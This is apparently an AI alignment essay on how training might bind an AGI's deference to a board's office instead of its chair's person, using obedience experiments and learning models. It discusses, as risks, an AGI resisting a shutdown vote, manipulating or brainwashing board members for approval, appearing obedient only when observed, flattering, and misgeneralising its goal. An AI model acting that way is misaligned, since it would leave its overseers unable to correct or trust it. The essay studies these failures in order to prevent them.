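The simplest way for an innate drive to reach a board is through further generalization by the Thought Assessors. A reader asked Byrnes how far such learning spreads, doubting that anyone would come to fear exercise bikes after a spider landed on one in a dark basement. Byrnes answered that a predictor would treat the bike, the basement and the lighting as weak evidence of danger, perhaps too weak for the person to notice. Spiders on five bikes in five different places would make the link between bikes and fear much stronger, and a long run of harmless bikes would weaken it again.

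If the AGI dealt with all seven members, in different rooms and over different channels, the board would be one of the few things common to every occasion. The link between the reflex and the concept of the board might then grow until the thought "the board meets on Tuesday" triggered the reflex without the AGI thinking of any particular member. The link could also fade if the AGI later read hundreds of board documents without dealing with a person in connection with them. A further problem is whether this learning would link the reflex more strongly to the board's name or to Alice's face.

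Human social instincts extend beyond humans. Some people care about the feelings of bees while others regard them as automatons, and Byrnes worries that an AGI might spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears. He also speculates that before roughly 1300–800 BC, adults in the Near East perceived realistic images as alive. Mesopotamians of that period fed and dressed the statues of their gods and took them to visit other statues. But bees, teddy bears and statues all have bodies, so these cases don't show that social instincts can extend to an office, which has none.

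A second route goes through an imagined approver. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes points out that people can care about how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character. The approver doesn't have to be present or even exist. Byrnes sees a safety advantage in this, because an AGI that wanted living people to admire it might brainwash them into doing so, but it can't brainwash somebody who doesn't exist.

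Byrnes then considers whether such a motive would last. On the pessimistic side, he argues that in the long run people need real experiences of winning approval and getting caught, and that they start to behave erratically or badly when they are isolated or hold unchecked power over others. On the optimistic side, he argues that Lee Kuan Yew held great power for 30 years and stayed fairly sane and humble, and that an AGI might have an adjustable setting that removes the need for such experiences. He concludes that some motives of this kind can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only in the right setup.

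An AGI might similarly imagine the board reading its logs, or picture a model chairperson with no particular face. However, Jesus and a cartoon hero both have names and temperaments. They show that an approver can be absent or fictional, but not that it can be impersonal, which is a stronger claim.

A more serious drawback is that the imagined board approves of whatever the AGI expects it to approve of. Deference matters most when the real board decides something the AGI did not expect. If the real board votes for a shutdown and the imagined one would have let the experiment finish, an AGI attached to the imagined board has a motive to resist. Designers could prevent this by making the AGI revise its imagined board to match the real one's decisions, but the more those decisions shape the imagined board, the more approval the AGI could gain by manipulating the real members.

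The remaining route is admiration for people who honour the office. Byrnes describes how this might work in the comments on *Social drives 2*, a 2025 post about Approval Reward. A reader had asked why wanting approval would lead people to punish others for breaking a norm. Byrnes replied that people get angry at those who make their lives worse, even over something as small as where the family eats, and that everyone learns to see such anger as a sign of what a person cares about. He then imagined a woman who deeply admires Doris, who values something such as honesty, loyalty or baggy jeans. The woman can win Doris's approval by valuing it too, and also by getting angry at somebody who doesn't. The reader found this plausible, provided that Byrnes could explain how somebody comes to count as a friend or an enemy.

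Suppose Doris is the company's lawyer. She carries out the board's decisions even when she argued against them, and she disapproves of colleagues who bypass the board. An AGI that wanted her approval would find it rewarding to defer to the board, and it might object when an engineer ignored one of the board's instructions. Doris's face and voice would set off the detector, so the board would not have to. The programmers could also choose whom the AGI admired. Byrnes thinks a video classifier, a program that recognises particular people on camera, would be enough for that, and he contrasts this with parents who can't stop their teenagers from admiring bad people.

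Other accounts of how people acquire norms make this route more plausible. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* argues that approval and disapproval have worked as reward and punishment since early in human history, and that norms begin to pass from one person to another through them. Emotion Researcher's *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations* describes psychological mechanisms that let people pick up whatever rules prevail around them, follow those rules and punish those who break them. On either account, the rule could be about almost anything, including an office.

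Following a rule and criticising those who break it are also the marks of what Hart called the internal aspect of rules. Admiration is therefore the most promising of the three routes, because it could give the AGI an attitude to the rule behind the office as well as to the people it meets. But an AGI that criticised the engineer only to impress Doris would just be imitating that attitude.

Byrnes has a similar doubt about relying on admiration. If an AGI wants the approval of someone called Hugh, its designers have little control over which of Hugh's preferences it will try to satisfy. Every occasion on which Hugh approved involved him showing approval, but some may not have involved honesty. Byrnes therefore expects the AGI to learn to seem honest before it learns to be honest. An AGI trained to please Doris could likewise learn to look obedient to the board whenever she might find out.

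Byrnes prefers to start from something the AGI innately enjoys. Somebody who loves wine comes to admire other people who love it, and then to take pride in being a wine connoisseur. Byrnes thinks an innate dislike of confusion could grow into pride in honesty in a similar way. The same dislike might encourage deference to a board, because the board's decisions settle what the AGI should do next, but any confident adviser's instructions would settle that too.

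### What programmers could install

Byrnes does not know how to give a brain-like AGI a complicated goal described in ordinary language, such as whatever an idealised version of humanity would want. He has ideas for installing some simpler targets, which he thinks would have to be atomic concepts, be concrete, have an immediate ground truth, and/or relate to people's feelings. The "and/or" is his, so meeting one of these conditions may be enough. He was writing about targets for an AGI that pursues its goal ruthlessly, so the conditions may not carry over exactly to a deference drive, but they still show where a board would cause difficulty.

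| Condition | Could a board meet it? | What the AGI might pursue instead |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic concept | Partly: "the board" may be one concept, but recognising the board's decisions takes many others | Anything that goes by the name |
| Concrete | No, although its members, documents and meeting room are concrete | Alice, or the letterhead |
| Immediate ground truth | Yes, if some device reports each valid decision as the board makes it | The device's signal |
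| People's feelings | Its members have feelings, but the board as a body has none | The pleasure of the members who affect the AGI most |

The circuits Byrnes describes most naturally target people's feelings, which are a poor guide to what a board has decided. Suppose the members vote four to three for a shutdown, and the four are mildly satisfied while the three are furious. An AGI that added up their feelings might conclude that it should keep running, even though it should stop under the charter.

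An AGI could also get the members' approval by the wrong means. Byrnes warns that an AGI that ruthlessly wanted people to be pleased with its answer in the short term would try to convince them it was right, whether or not it was. One that wanted them to be pleased in the long term might take over the world and brainwash them. Both dangers remain when the people it wants to please are the members of a board.

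Byrnes's remedy is to mix in motives such as honesty and sincere helpfulness. He thinks these have to come from pride in one's self-image, which in humans grows out of Approval Reward. The same approach might help a board if the AGI took pride in being the kind of system that answers to its board. However, none of the four conditions describes a self-image, and Byrnes offers no method for choosing one precisely.

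He doesn't offer his theory as support for a deferential AGI either. He considered an AGI that wants to help people with whatever they are already doing, and judged it worse and harder to build than the AGI he favours, which tries to work out the truth and tell people about it. One of his reasons is that most people don't find it helpful when somebody keeps pressing a disagreement, so an AGI that was proud of its helpfulness would tend to flatter them.

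### Reaching the right concept

The argument that an innate drive cannot reach an abstract concept fails because one of its premises, that signals about people come only from simple detectors, is false. Detectors supply the first signals, but a trained Thought Assessor can supply the same signals in response to a thought, even one about somebody absent or fictional. Applying this to a board is an extrapolation from Byrnes's theory, but nothing in the theory rules it out. The other two premises, that the Steering Subsystem responds only to signals it can use and that an office has no face, still hold.

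In a brain that works as Byrnes describes, detectors also continue to supply the ground truth, so the AGI would learn much about deferring to the board from dealing with people. The drive could still reach the concept of the board, but this learning wouldn't particularly favor the board as the charter defines it.

A gosling has a similar problem. *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* sketches how imprinting might work, though Byrnes says he hasn't read deeply about it. In this sketch, a crude detector in the gosling's brain responds to anything roughly like a mother between 13 and 16 hours after hatching, and a predictor learns the appearance of whatever is in view. The learning then stops permanently, and the gosling follows that object around. The object is almost always its mother, but goslings separated from their mothers have imprinted on boots and boxes. In both cases an innate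 drive has attached to something the gosling had to learn about, but the attachment helps the gosling only when the object is its mother.

The AGI's drive could attach to the wrong thing in more ways than the gosling's, because so many concepts are similar to that of the board. It could attach to Alice, to the seven current members as individuals, to the phrase "the board has decided" or to anyone who sounds official. While Alice is chair and nobody abuses their position, all of these would lead to nearly the same behavior. Programmers who saw the social attention reflex fire at the word "board" would know that the drive responded to more than faces and voices, but they would not know whether the AGI would still defer to Alice after Ben replaced her as chair.

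## What experiments on people show about deference to roles and groups

Humans are the only known case in which innate social drives seem to extend to institutions. People obey officials they have never met, and some die for their country. They may do so for different reasons, not all of which would lead an AGI to accept Ben in place of Alice. A person who defers to a role accepts orders from whoever holds it. Another may first trust a doctor because of his role, but come to trust him personally and continue to do so after he retires. Someone else may obey because she believes in the purpose of the orders, and would stop if they no longer served it.

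The best test would put people under one officeholder, replace that officeholder, and then have the old and new ones give conflicting orders. None of the well-known obedience experiments did this. Researchers changed who gave the orders, from where and in what clothes, and some of those changes help separate deference to a role from deference to a person or a cause. But the participants had spent years learning about scientists, doctors and guards, so the results can't show how much of the response is innate.

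### Milgram's stand-ins

Between August 1961 and May 1962, the psychologist Stanley Milgram recruited members of the public for what he described as a study of learning. An experimenter told each participant to give a "learner" an electric shock for every wrong answer, increasing the shock by 15 volts each time, up to 450. The learner was an actor and the shocks were fake. In the standard version, participants could hear the learner cry out from the next room, and 25 of 40 continued to 450 volts.

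Milgram ran 23 versions. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, checked the counts against his handwritten data sheets at Yale. These are the versions that bear most on authority:

| Version | Participants who went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Standard | 25 of 40 |
| Learner mentions heart trouble at the start | 26 of 40 |
| Heart trouble, with different actors as experimenter and learner | 20 of 40 |
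| Heart trouble, in a dingy office in Bridgeport instead of at Yale | 19 of 40 |
| Experimenter leaves and gives a phone number | 9 of 40 |
| Experimenter leaves recorded instructions | 15 of 40 |
| Experimenter leaves and puts a fellow participant in charge | 11 of 20 |
| Experimenter leaves, and a fellow participant suggests the voltages without being in charge | 4 of 20 |
| Two experimenters disagree about whether to continue | 4 of 20 |
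| One of two experimenters takes the learner's place | 13 of 20 |
| Experimenter and learner swap roles | 0 of 20 |

Milgram's Bridgeport result is weak evidence for deference to an institution, although psychologists often cite it as evidence that participants were deferring to Yale. Changing the actors at Yale lowered the number of participants who obeyed almost as much as moving the experiment to Bridgeport did. When Nick Haslam and colleagues combined 21 versions of the experiment, with 740 participants, they found no reliable link between the status of the setting and obedience. Only one version took place away from Yale, so they could have missed a modest effect.

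The versions with a fellow participant (actually another actor) come closest to Ben's succession. When the departing experimenter gave this man authority to choose the shocks, 11 of 20 participants continued to the highest shock, compared with 4 of 20 when the man only suggested the voltages. One would expect this difference if deference followed an appointment.

Nick Haslam and colleagues attribute the low figure instead to a lack of explicit orders. Across all the versions, only 12 percent of participants reached 450 volts when nobody gave explicit orders to increase the shocks, compared with 49 percent when somebody did, and the man who made suggestions gave no such orders. They classify both stand-ins as illegitimate authorities because neither was a scientist. Their analysis links illegitimacy to higher obedience, though they warn that this result may be unreliable. On Hart's account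 of succession, however, the man put in charge had a claim to the position that the other man lacked. The two versions differ in both the appointment and the orders, and each had only 20 participants, so comparing them cannot show which difference mattered.

In Milgram's experiments, the experimenter's authority seems to have depended on the position he was in. When one of two experimenters took the learner's place, 13 of 20 participants went to 450 volts, about the same proportion as with an ordinary learner, so being a scientist gave him no special protection. But when the experimenter and learner swapped roles, so that an ordinary man gave the orders, nobody went to the end. Together, these two results are the best evidence in Milgram's work that people defer to a role, which a person can leave behind and a stranger cannot acquire just by taking the experimenter's place.

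Other versions of Milgram's experiment show how much obedience depended on the experimenter being in the room. When he left and gave participants his phone number, only 9 of 40 reached 450 volts, although his role and the study's connection to Yale were unchanged. With recorded instructions, 15 of 40 did. A board has no physical presence, so it is always absent in this sense. If an AGI's social drives worked like those of Milgram's participants, a written decision from the board might influence it less than Alice standing beside the machine.

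When two experimenters gave conflicting orders, 4 of 20 participants continued to the end. Both experimenters held the same role, so participants could not choose between them by deferring to the role. This result may be weak evidence about divided authority in general, because one experimenter was telling participants to stop, which they probably wanted to do anyway.

All of these numbers should be treated with some caution. Nick Haslam and colleagues note that the experimenter often departed from his script and that many participants doubted the set-up. Later work has nevertheless found high obedience again. In a 2017 experiment, *Perpetrator as a Potential Victim*, 35 of 40 participants pressed all ten buttons on a shock machine. That experiment varied whether participants expected to change places with the victim, but not who gave the orders, so it does not show whether they were obeying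 the role or the person.

### A voice on the telephone and a man in uniform

Milgram's participants had met the experimenter, but Charles Hofling and his colleagues tested nurses who had never met the man giving them orders. Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)* reports that a caller who introduced himself as Dr Smith telephoned 22 nurses on night duty at a psychiatric hospital. He told each nurse to give a patient 20 milligrams of a drug called Astroten, and said he was in a desperate hurry and would sign the form when he arrived. The drug was a sugar pill, but its label gave 10 milligrams as the daily maximum. It was also not on the ward's stock list, and hospital rules barred nurses from giving medication on a telephoned order. Twenty-one of the nurses began to comply before a hidden observer stopped them.

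The nurses could not have been loyal to Dr Smith personally, so this looks like deference to the role of doctor. But they had only his word that he was a doctor, and just one of them questioned who he was. They were also breaking hospital rules on what a doctor could order by telephone. In interviews afterwards, nurses said doctors often gave orders this way and became annoyed if anyone refused. So the nurses deferred to the doctor's role as they knew it from the ward, which was broader than the role set out in the rules. An AGI that learned about its board by watching the company's staff might pick up the same kind of shortcuts.

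Some of the compliance may not have been deference. About half of the 21 nurses who complied had not noticed that the dose was too high. The others assumed that a doctor's dose must be safe, which is a judgment about expertise.

Hofling also asked 33 nurses and student nurses at another hospital what they would do, and 31 said they would refuse. The comparison is loose because these were different people, mostly students, and they were not responding to a real telephone call. It still suggests that an AGI's designers should not rely on the AGI's own predictions of how it will behave when Ben takes over.

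Rank and Jacobson obtained the opposite result in 1977. Their caller used the name of a real doctor whom the nurses knew, the drug was Valium, and the nurses were free to consult colleagues. Only 2 of the 18 nurses prepared to give the overdose. A teaching text from JoVE attributes the difference to the chance to discuss the order, but the researchers changed three things at once, and any of them might explain it. The result does show that the role of doctor was not enough by itself to make most nurses obey when they understood the drug and could ask for advice.

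Simply Psychology describes a 2020 simulation study by Delaloye and colleagues in which an actor playing a senior doctor gave 48 teams an incorrect drug order during a staged emergency with a child. Half the teams followed the order, and they were more likely to do so when the actor behaved more hierarchically. He played a senior doctor every time, so the role cannot explain that difference, which suggests that the teams were also responding to the person in the role. The link is only an association, and team members' willingness to challenge one another also mattered.

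*The Social Power of a Uniform* (Bickman, 1974) describes experiments in which clothes signalled a role. An experimenter dressed as a civilian, a milkman or a guard stopped people in the street and asked them to pick up a paper bag, give a dime to a stranger or move away from a bus stop. People complied more with the guard than with the other two. In a second experiment, which used only the dime request, compliance did not depend on whether the guard watched them. This counts against fear of being caught as the explanation, and Bickman concluded that the guard's power most likely came from legitimacy. But college students who answered his questionnaires did not rate the guard as more legitimate or more powerful than the milkman or the civilian.

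The size of the effect is uncertain because popular accounts disagree. Coglode's *We have a strong tendency to comply with those in charge* reports a sample of 153 pedestrians and compliance with the dime request of 89 percent for the guard and 33 percent for the civilian. Put This On's *The Roots And Perception Of Police Uniforms* (2020) gives 38 and 19 percent without separating the requests.

The pedestrians in Bickman's experiment knew nothing about the man except what he wore, so they were responding to his apparent role. The uniform worked even though a guard has no power to make passers-by give money to strangers, and it would have worked for anyone who could obtain one. A drive modelled on this response could make an AGI obey any order on the board's letterhead, including orders the board never issued or had no power to issue.

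### Serving a cause

Milgram thought that people facing an authority enter an "agentic state", in which they see themselves as instruments of someone else's wishes and stop feeling responsible. The psychologists Alexander Haslam (not the Nick Haslam who reanalysed the counts) and Stephen Reicher reject this. On their view, which they call engaged followership, Milgram's participants believed in science, identified with the project, and trusted the experimenter as its representative. They gave the shocks despite their reservations because they thought it was right.

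Some of the support comes from interviews with Milgram's own participants after the experiment. Birney, Reicher and colleagues (2022), in *Engaged followership and toxic science*, cite an analysis of these interviews in which 11 of 46 participants volunteered that they had continued because they were convinced it was important. Obedience was also higher in the versions of Milgram's experiment where raters expected participants to identify with the experimenter rather than the learner, although Haslam, Reicher and colleagues (2015), in *Shock Treatment*, acknowledge that the ratings are post hoc.

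Birney and colleagues tested the idea with a task that gets steadily more unpleasant but harms nobody. Participants looked at 30 photographs of groups, starting with the Ku Klux Klan and ending with a family in a park, and had to pick an insulting adjective for each. They could stop at any point. The researchers told some participants that the study would advance neuroscience and others that it would advance social science, which people tend to regard as less scientific. If participants kept going in order to serve science, those in the neuroscience group should have gone further.

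In the first study, with 198 postgraduates, they did, by an average of 22.8 photographs to 18.1. In the second, the averages were 27.5 and 25.8, but only among the 396 of 520 people who clearly understood the task. The effect disappeared when the researchers included everyone. A third study, with 382 people, found no difference. The researchers suggest that the COVID-19 pandemic had raised the standing of social science by then, which is possible but hard to check.

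In the fourth study, 306 people rated how scientific the task had seemed. Those who found it more scientific also tended to trust the researchers more and feel happier about taking part, and people with these attitudes went slightly further in the task. But the direct correlation between how scientific people found the task and how far they went was only 0.01. Engaged followership remains plausible after the four studies, but they provide little experimental support for its central prediction.

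Other experiments also gave mixed results. *Participant concerns for the Learner in a Virtual Reality replication* (2018) found that identifying with science affected participants' stress and how much they helped the learner, but its authors, who favour engaged followership, do not count this as support for it. In a 2021 experiment with real shocks and no cover story (*A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority*), some participants who obeyed said they had done it for science, while others cited respect for authority.

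*Contesting the "Nature" Of Conformity* (2012) describes stronger evidence that assigning someone a role does not make other people defer to it. In the BBC Prison Study, Haslam and Reicher randomly assigned men to be guards or prisoners and did not tell the guards how to behave. The men did not automatically adopt their roles. The prisoners came to identify with one another, successfully challenged the guards and set up a more equal system. Later, a group who disliked that system plotted to replace it with a much harsher hierarchy. The prisoners did not accept the rule behind the guards' position, and on Hart's account an office depends on that acceptance.

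If engaged followership is right, copying human obedience into an AGI has a problem. An AGI that obeyed the board because it believed in the company's research would look deferential as long as the board's orders advanced that research. If the board then voted to end the project, the AGI's belief in the research would give it a reason to disobey. Replacing Alice with Ben would cause no trouble, since the AGI was never attached to either of them, but the board could lose control of it without any change of members.

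### Thinking of a group as one mind

Deferring to a board requires some way of thinking about the board itself, whereas people can obey a doctor or a scientist while thinking only of that individual. Jenkins, Dodell-Feder and colleagues (2014), in *The Neural Bases of Directed and Spontaneous Mental State Attributions*, investigated whether people can think about a group itself, or whether "the company wants" is just shorthand for what its members want.

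In one experiment, 116 students and staff at Yale read eight short stories. In one story, the members of a group that campaigns against the death penalty also like history, so they form a historical society with exactly the same membership. In another, a community association is split between punk fans who can't stand classical music and classical fans who dislike punk, and it settles on classic rock. Some participants judged whether the group had a certain attitude, others whether each member had it, and others whether any member did.

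Participants distinguished a group's attitudes from those of its members. They were less willing to attribute an attitude to the group when a story gave it only to the members. When a story gave an attitude only to the group, as with classic rock, they attributed it to the group and not to the members. The AGI would need a similar distinction, because the board's seven members might also make up the company's pension committee, and the AGI should defer to them only when they act as the board.

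In a second experiment, the researchers scanned the brains of 19 people as they read statements about individuals, organisations and objects. One statement said that a man called George Hailwood was sure rutabaga production was going down. Another said that the United Food Corp. was sure of it, and a third gave statistics showing the decline without mentioning anyone's opinion. Three regions that usually respond when people think about other people's minds were more active for both the man and the company than for the statistics. None of them responded significantly differently to the man and the company. The result was the same when participants answered questions that asked them to predict behaviour without using words like "think" or "want", such as whether George or the company would recall contaminated asparagus.

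Finding no difference in a study of 19 people is weak evidence that none exists. Jenkins and colleagues also concede that participants may have pictured the company's employees, although the statements mentioned none. A 2013 study by Contreras and colleagues had already found activity in the same regions when people judged the preferences of individuals and of collections of people. Its title refers to "distinct patterns" of response within those regions, so the overlap may be less complete than it looks.

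These findings suggest that whatever the human brain uses to understand people can also handle an organisation with no face. They don't measure deference, since a person can think that a company has intentions and still ignore its instructions. They therefore help more with the concept of a board than with the drive to defer to it.

The drive might need perceived feelings as well as beliefs and intentions, because social rewards in Byrnes's theory depend on what somebody seems to feel. Knobe and Prinz argued in 2008 that people readily say a corporation believes or intends something but find it odd to say that it feels joy or pain. Other researchers dispute this, and Phelan, Arico and Nichols called the divide an "alleged discontinuity" in a 2012 paper. If Knobe and Prinz are right, an AGI with human-like intuitions could understand that the board intends a shutdown without sensing that the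 board would be displeased if the AGI refused. It would attribute any displeasure it imagined to Alice, Ben or another member.

### Treating a group as family

Some people have a visceral sense of being one with a group, a person or a value, which psychologists call identity fusion. *What Sustains Wars* (2025) describes a common test in which participants choose how far a small circle marked "Me" overlaps with a larger one for the group. *The Radicalization of Brexit Activists* reports that over 70 percent of the campaigners it surveyed at demonstrations were fused with their group, compared with 41 percent of participants in the original study by Swann and colleagues.

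Feelings of kinship seem to be part of the explanation. *Fusing concept to theory*, a 2025 review, reports that Swann and colleagues (2014) drew people's attention to biological traits they shared with their group. This made them feel more like kin, which made them more willing to fight or die for the group. The review adds that feelings of kinship help explain the link between fusion and extreme self-sacrifice among American citizens and football fans. These groups are far too large for their members to know one another, so a response that presumably evolved for relatives extends to strangers.

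*The evolution of extreme cooperation via shared dysphoric experiences* (2017) found, in studies of military veterans, college fraternity and sorority members, football fans, martial arts practitioners and twins, that shared suffering also produces fusion and a willingness to make sacrifices. In the Libyan revolution of 2011, according to *Identity fusion can foster intergroup trust and willingness to cooperate* (2025), almost half of the frontline fighters felt more fused with their battalion than with their own families. But their loyalty may have been to the people they had faced danger with, and they might feel little for the battalion if all those people were replaced.

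Fusion with a nation or a value is harder to explain as loyalty to companions. *What Sustains Wars* mentions "imagined kin" such as a motherland, which turns the country into a relative. *Shared dysphoric experiences activate identity fusion, but not forever* (2025) lists freedom and democracy among the things people can fuse with, and these have no members. They are the clearest human examples of strong attachment to an abstraction, but they are causes rather than offices, and someone devoted to democracy may feel no duty to obey whoever wins an election.

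It is unclear how long fusion lasts. Under the theory's irrevocability principle, the bond is stable and long-lasting, but the 2025 paper's title says that fusion from shared suffering does not last forever. Much of the research also asks people what they would sacrifice, and Hofling's questionnaires suggest that such answers are a poor guide to what people would actually do.

Even lasting fusion would be the wrong model for a deference drive, because the theory also holds that fused people feel empowered and in control of the group. They are prepared to suffer for the group but may not let it correct them. An AGI that felt this way about the board might defend it against a takeover, then ignore a vote that it thought would harm the board.

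## Why training can attach deference to the person instead of the office

The AGI's record under Alice fits both "obey Alice" and "obey the board", even if the programmers send the deference predictor a correct ground-truth signal after every announcement she makes. Which rule the predictor learns therefore depends on which cue is easier to pick up and which one the AGI encounters first.

### How a gosling settles on one goose

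The sketch of imprinting in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* shows how a drive can fix on one individual. Over a few hours, a gosling's predictor, which takes its inputs mainly from vision, learns what the gosling's mother looks like. The Steering Subsystem then sends the predictor an error signal of zero whatever happens, so it stops learning. After that, an innate rule rewards the gosling for being near its mother, looking at her and planning to get closer.

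Although the innate detector accepts almost anything, the trained predictor picks out one particular goose. This suits a gosling, which needs its own mother and never has to accept a replacement. One reader of the post pointed out that a mother goose's appearance hardly changes, so her gosling may never need to update its predictor.

A deference drive built the same way would fail when Alice's term ended. If the programmers wrote a crude detector for people in authority, trained the predictor during the AGI's first weeks with Alice and then froze it, the predictor would respond to Alice's appearance, and no correction during Ben's term could change that. Letting the predictor keep learning might not help while Alice was still chair. Another reader suggested that a gosling that knows its mother by sight could then learn her voice and smell, because they occur whenever she is in view. An AGI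 could likewise learn Alice's voice and turns of phrase, and become more firmly attached to her.

Byrnes proposes a video classifier in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*. If programmers used it to choose whom the AGI admires, they could build deference to a person instead of an office into the ground truth. A classifier that recognises Alice, the chair, will keep sending signals for her after she retires, until somebody edits its list of faces. Programmers can avoid that error by keeping the list up to date, but even when every label is right, it remains ambiguous whether the AGI should defer to Alice or to whoever is chair.

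### Splitting the credit between a face and a role

In 1972 the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published a rule for how animals learn which cues predict an event. Each cue has a strength, and the animal's prediction is the sum of the strengths of all the cues present. After each trial, every cue that was present changes by this amount:

change in strength = salience of the cue × (what happened − what the cues together predicted)

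Salience measures how readily the animal learns about a cue. (The full rule also has a learning rate that depends on the event, which is set to 1 here.)

In this example, the event is the ground-truth signal for deference, with a value of 1. Alice's face is vivid, so its salience is 0.5. The AGI has to infer her role as chair, so the role's salience is 0.1. Both cues start with a strength of zero and are present whenever she announces a decision.

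| Announcement | Error before learning | Strength of Alice's face | Strength of the chair's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Second | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.14 |
| Third | 0.16 | 0.78 | 0.16 |
| Fourth | 0.06 | 0.81 | 0.16 |
| In the long run | 0 | 0.83 | 0.17 |

The two cues always share the same error, so Alice's face gains five times as much strength as the role. Learning stops when their strengths add up to 1, and by then the face has five sixths of the credit.

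When Ben makes his first announcement, only the role is familiar, and the AGI's prediction is 0.17. If Alice telephones from home that evening with an order of her own, and her voice counts for as much as her face, the prediction is 0.83. The charter requires 1 for Ben and 0 for Alice. Nobody would have noticed the problem while Alice was announcing the board's decisions, because the strengths of the role and her face always added up to 1, the correct prediction.

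This example illustrates the problem but does not model a real AGI. Its saliences are invented, and a real Thought Assessor would take in a vast number of features and could learn about combinations of them instead of adding up separate strengths. But its learning would stop for the same reason, because once the cues together predict the correction, no error remains to shift credit from the face to the role.

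Salience also depends on what information the predictor receives. Rats easily learn to freeze at a sound that precedes a shock and to feel sick at a taste that precedes vomiting, but they do not easily learn to freeze at a taste or feel sick at a sound. Byrnes suggests that the predictor for nausea may receive information about tastes but not about sounds. Programmers could give the deference predictor little information about faces and voices. With saliences of 0.1 for the face and 0.5 for the role, Ben would inherit 0.83. But because of the grounding problem, programmers would struggle to find the parts of the world-model that carry information about offices.

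### What the AGI meets first

The split is worse if the AGI learns about the face before the role. In the late 1960s the psychologist Leon Kamin taught rats that a noise preceded a shock, then presented the noise and a light together before the same shock. These rats showed little fear of the light on its own, but rats trained with the noise and light together from the start did fear it. The Rescorla–Wagner rule explains this effect, called blocking, by the lack of prediction error: the noise already predicted the shock, so the rats learned little about the light.

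If Alice's face has reached a strength of 1 when the AGI first grasps that she is the chair, the role gains nothing. If her face has reached 0.94, the two cues share the remaining 0.06, and the role gains 0.01 of it. Ben would then start with almost no authority, even though the AGI might by then be able to explain the charter to him.

An AGI that learned from scratch among people would probably meet its cues in that order. Byrnes argues that a brain can like or dislike only what its world-model already contains. A recurring face is a fairly simple pattern, while the office of chair depends on terms, seats, votes and a rule that other people accept. If the programmers begin sending corrections before the AGI has formed the concept of the office, the corrections can attach to Alice but not to her office. Byrnes also expects the first concept that predicts a signal well to remain the predictor,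 for the same reason that Kamin's light gained so little.

Designers might therefore hold back the deference signal until the AGI has read about company law and watched recordings of many boards at work. That would prevent blocking but not the split between 0.83 and 0.17, which arose even though both cues were available from the first announcement. It would also leave a fairly knowledgeable AGI running for some time with no drive to defer to anyone.

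Programmers could also use timing by stopping the learning at a good moment. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes considers whether they could lock in an AGI's motives after it has learned to win approval honestly but before it has learned to win it by deceit. He doubts they could, because he expects the AGI to learn the deceitful methods first. Stopping early also wouldn't help bind the AGI to the board, because it would preserve the attachment to Alice. The programmers would have to wait until that attachment had shifted to the office.

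### Rotating the chair

The obvious way to separate Alice from the chair is to let other people hold the office during training. Suppose all seven members take turns as chair, and the AGI receives the signal whenever the current chair announces a decision. Every announcement then slightly strengthens the link between the role and the signal, whereas the link to a member's face strengthens only when that member is chair.

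With the same saliences as before, training that keeps returning to all seven chairs until no error remains gives the role a strength of 0.58 and each face 0.42. For *n* chairs, the role's strength is *n*/(*n* + 5), because the role gains a fifth as much strength as all the faces combined, and the strengths of the role and any one face must add up to 1. A newcomer would inherit 0.58 instead of 0.17, but reaching 0.90 would take 45 different chairs.

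Rotation alone cannot remove the faces' share, because in this training nobody gives an order except while in office. The AGI also needs practice with former chairs whose orders carry no authority. After Alice's term, she tells the AGI to stop an experiment, and the correct signal is 0. Two conditions then have to hold together:

- When Alice speaks as chair, face + role = 1.
- When Alice speaks after her term, face = 0.

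The only solution is 0 for her face and 1 for the role. Ben's face must also be 0, since his face and the role have to add up to 1 as well.

Reaching that solution takes many repetitions. Alice's face starts with a strength of 0.83 and the role with 0.17. The first order she gives out of office lowers her face to 0.42. If she next speaks as chair, the AGI's prediction is now too low, so her face recovers to 0.63 while the role rises only to 0.21. The role reaches 0.90 after 33 such pairs. The trainers would therefore have to move Alice in and out of office repeatedly. They could hardly do this with the real board, but they could with a practice board that has very short terms.

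Both kinds of trial are necessary. If the trainers gave the AGI only Alice's powerless orders, it would stop deferring to her, but the role would stay at 0.17. The AGI would then have no strong tendency to defer to anyone.

### Rules that still fit

The calculation treats "the chair's role" as a single cue. In practice, that cue would be whatever the official announcements had in common, which might be much simpler than an office. If every chair in training sat at the head of the table, the rule "defer to whoever sits at the head of the table" would pass every test so far. The trainers could add cases to rule it out, but they would then need to look for other rules that still fit.

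| Rule the AGI might have learned | Practice case that would expose it |
|---|---|
| Defer to whoever sits in the chair's seat | A visitor sits there while Ben chairs the meeting by video |
| Defer to the chair, whatever the board decided | Ben gives an order that the board never adopted |
| Defer only when the chair makes the announcement | Ben is ill and Carla properly announces a decision |
| Defer to whoever the staff obey | The staff go on taking orders from Alice after she retires |
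| Defer to whoever the trainers believe is chair | The trainers are wrong about who won an election |

The last rule is different because the trainers can't write a case that would expose it. They supply the labels, so if they are wrong about the election, the label will be wrong too. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) analyses this problem for systems trained to answer questions honestly. Even when every label is correct, the training does not determine whether a system learns to give the correct answer or the answer its human evaluator would give, because both policies are optimal on the training data and give different answers only when the evaluator makes a mistake.

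This would matter most when succession to the board is disputed. An AGI that had learned the evaluators' opinion would defer to the candidate they favoured, and a group that wanted to take over the board would only have to persuade or replace the evaluators.

### Agents that learned the wrong goal

Researchers have produced similar errors, which they call goal misgeneralisation, in game-playing agents. In a new situation, an agent keeps the skills it learned in training but uses them to pursue a goal its designers did not intend.

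The best-known case comes from Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game that gives a reward only for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end, avoiding obstacles as skilfully as before. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses the experiment to explain the problem.

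The agent sometimes hits the coin by accident, so its goal is harder to judge from its score. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that, in a later version of the experiment, a baseline agent got the coin 55.5 percent of the time and the normally trained agent did only 3.63 percent better, perhaps because it was better at staying alive. Similarly, an AGI that deferred to Alice instead of the board could do well on a test of obedience to the board if Alice and the board usually agreed.

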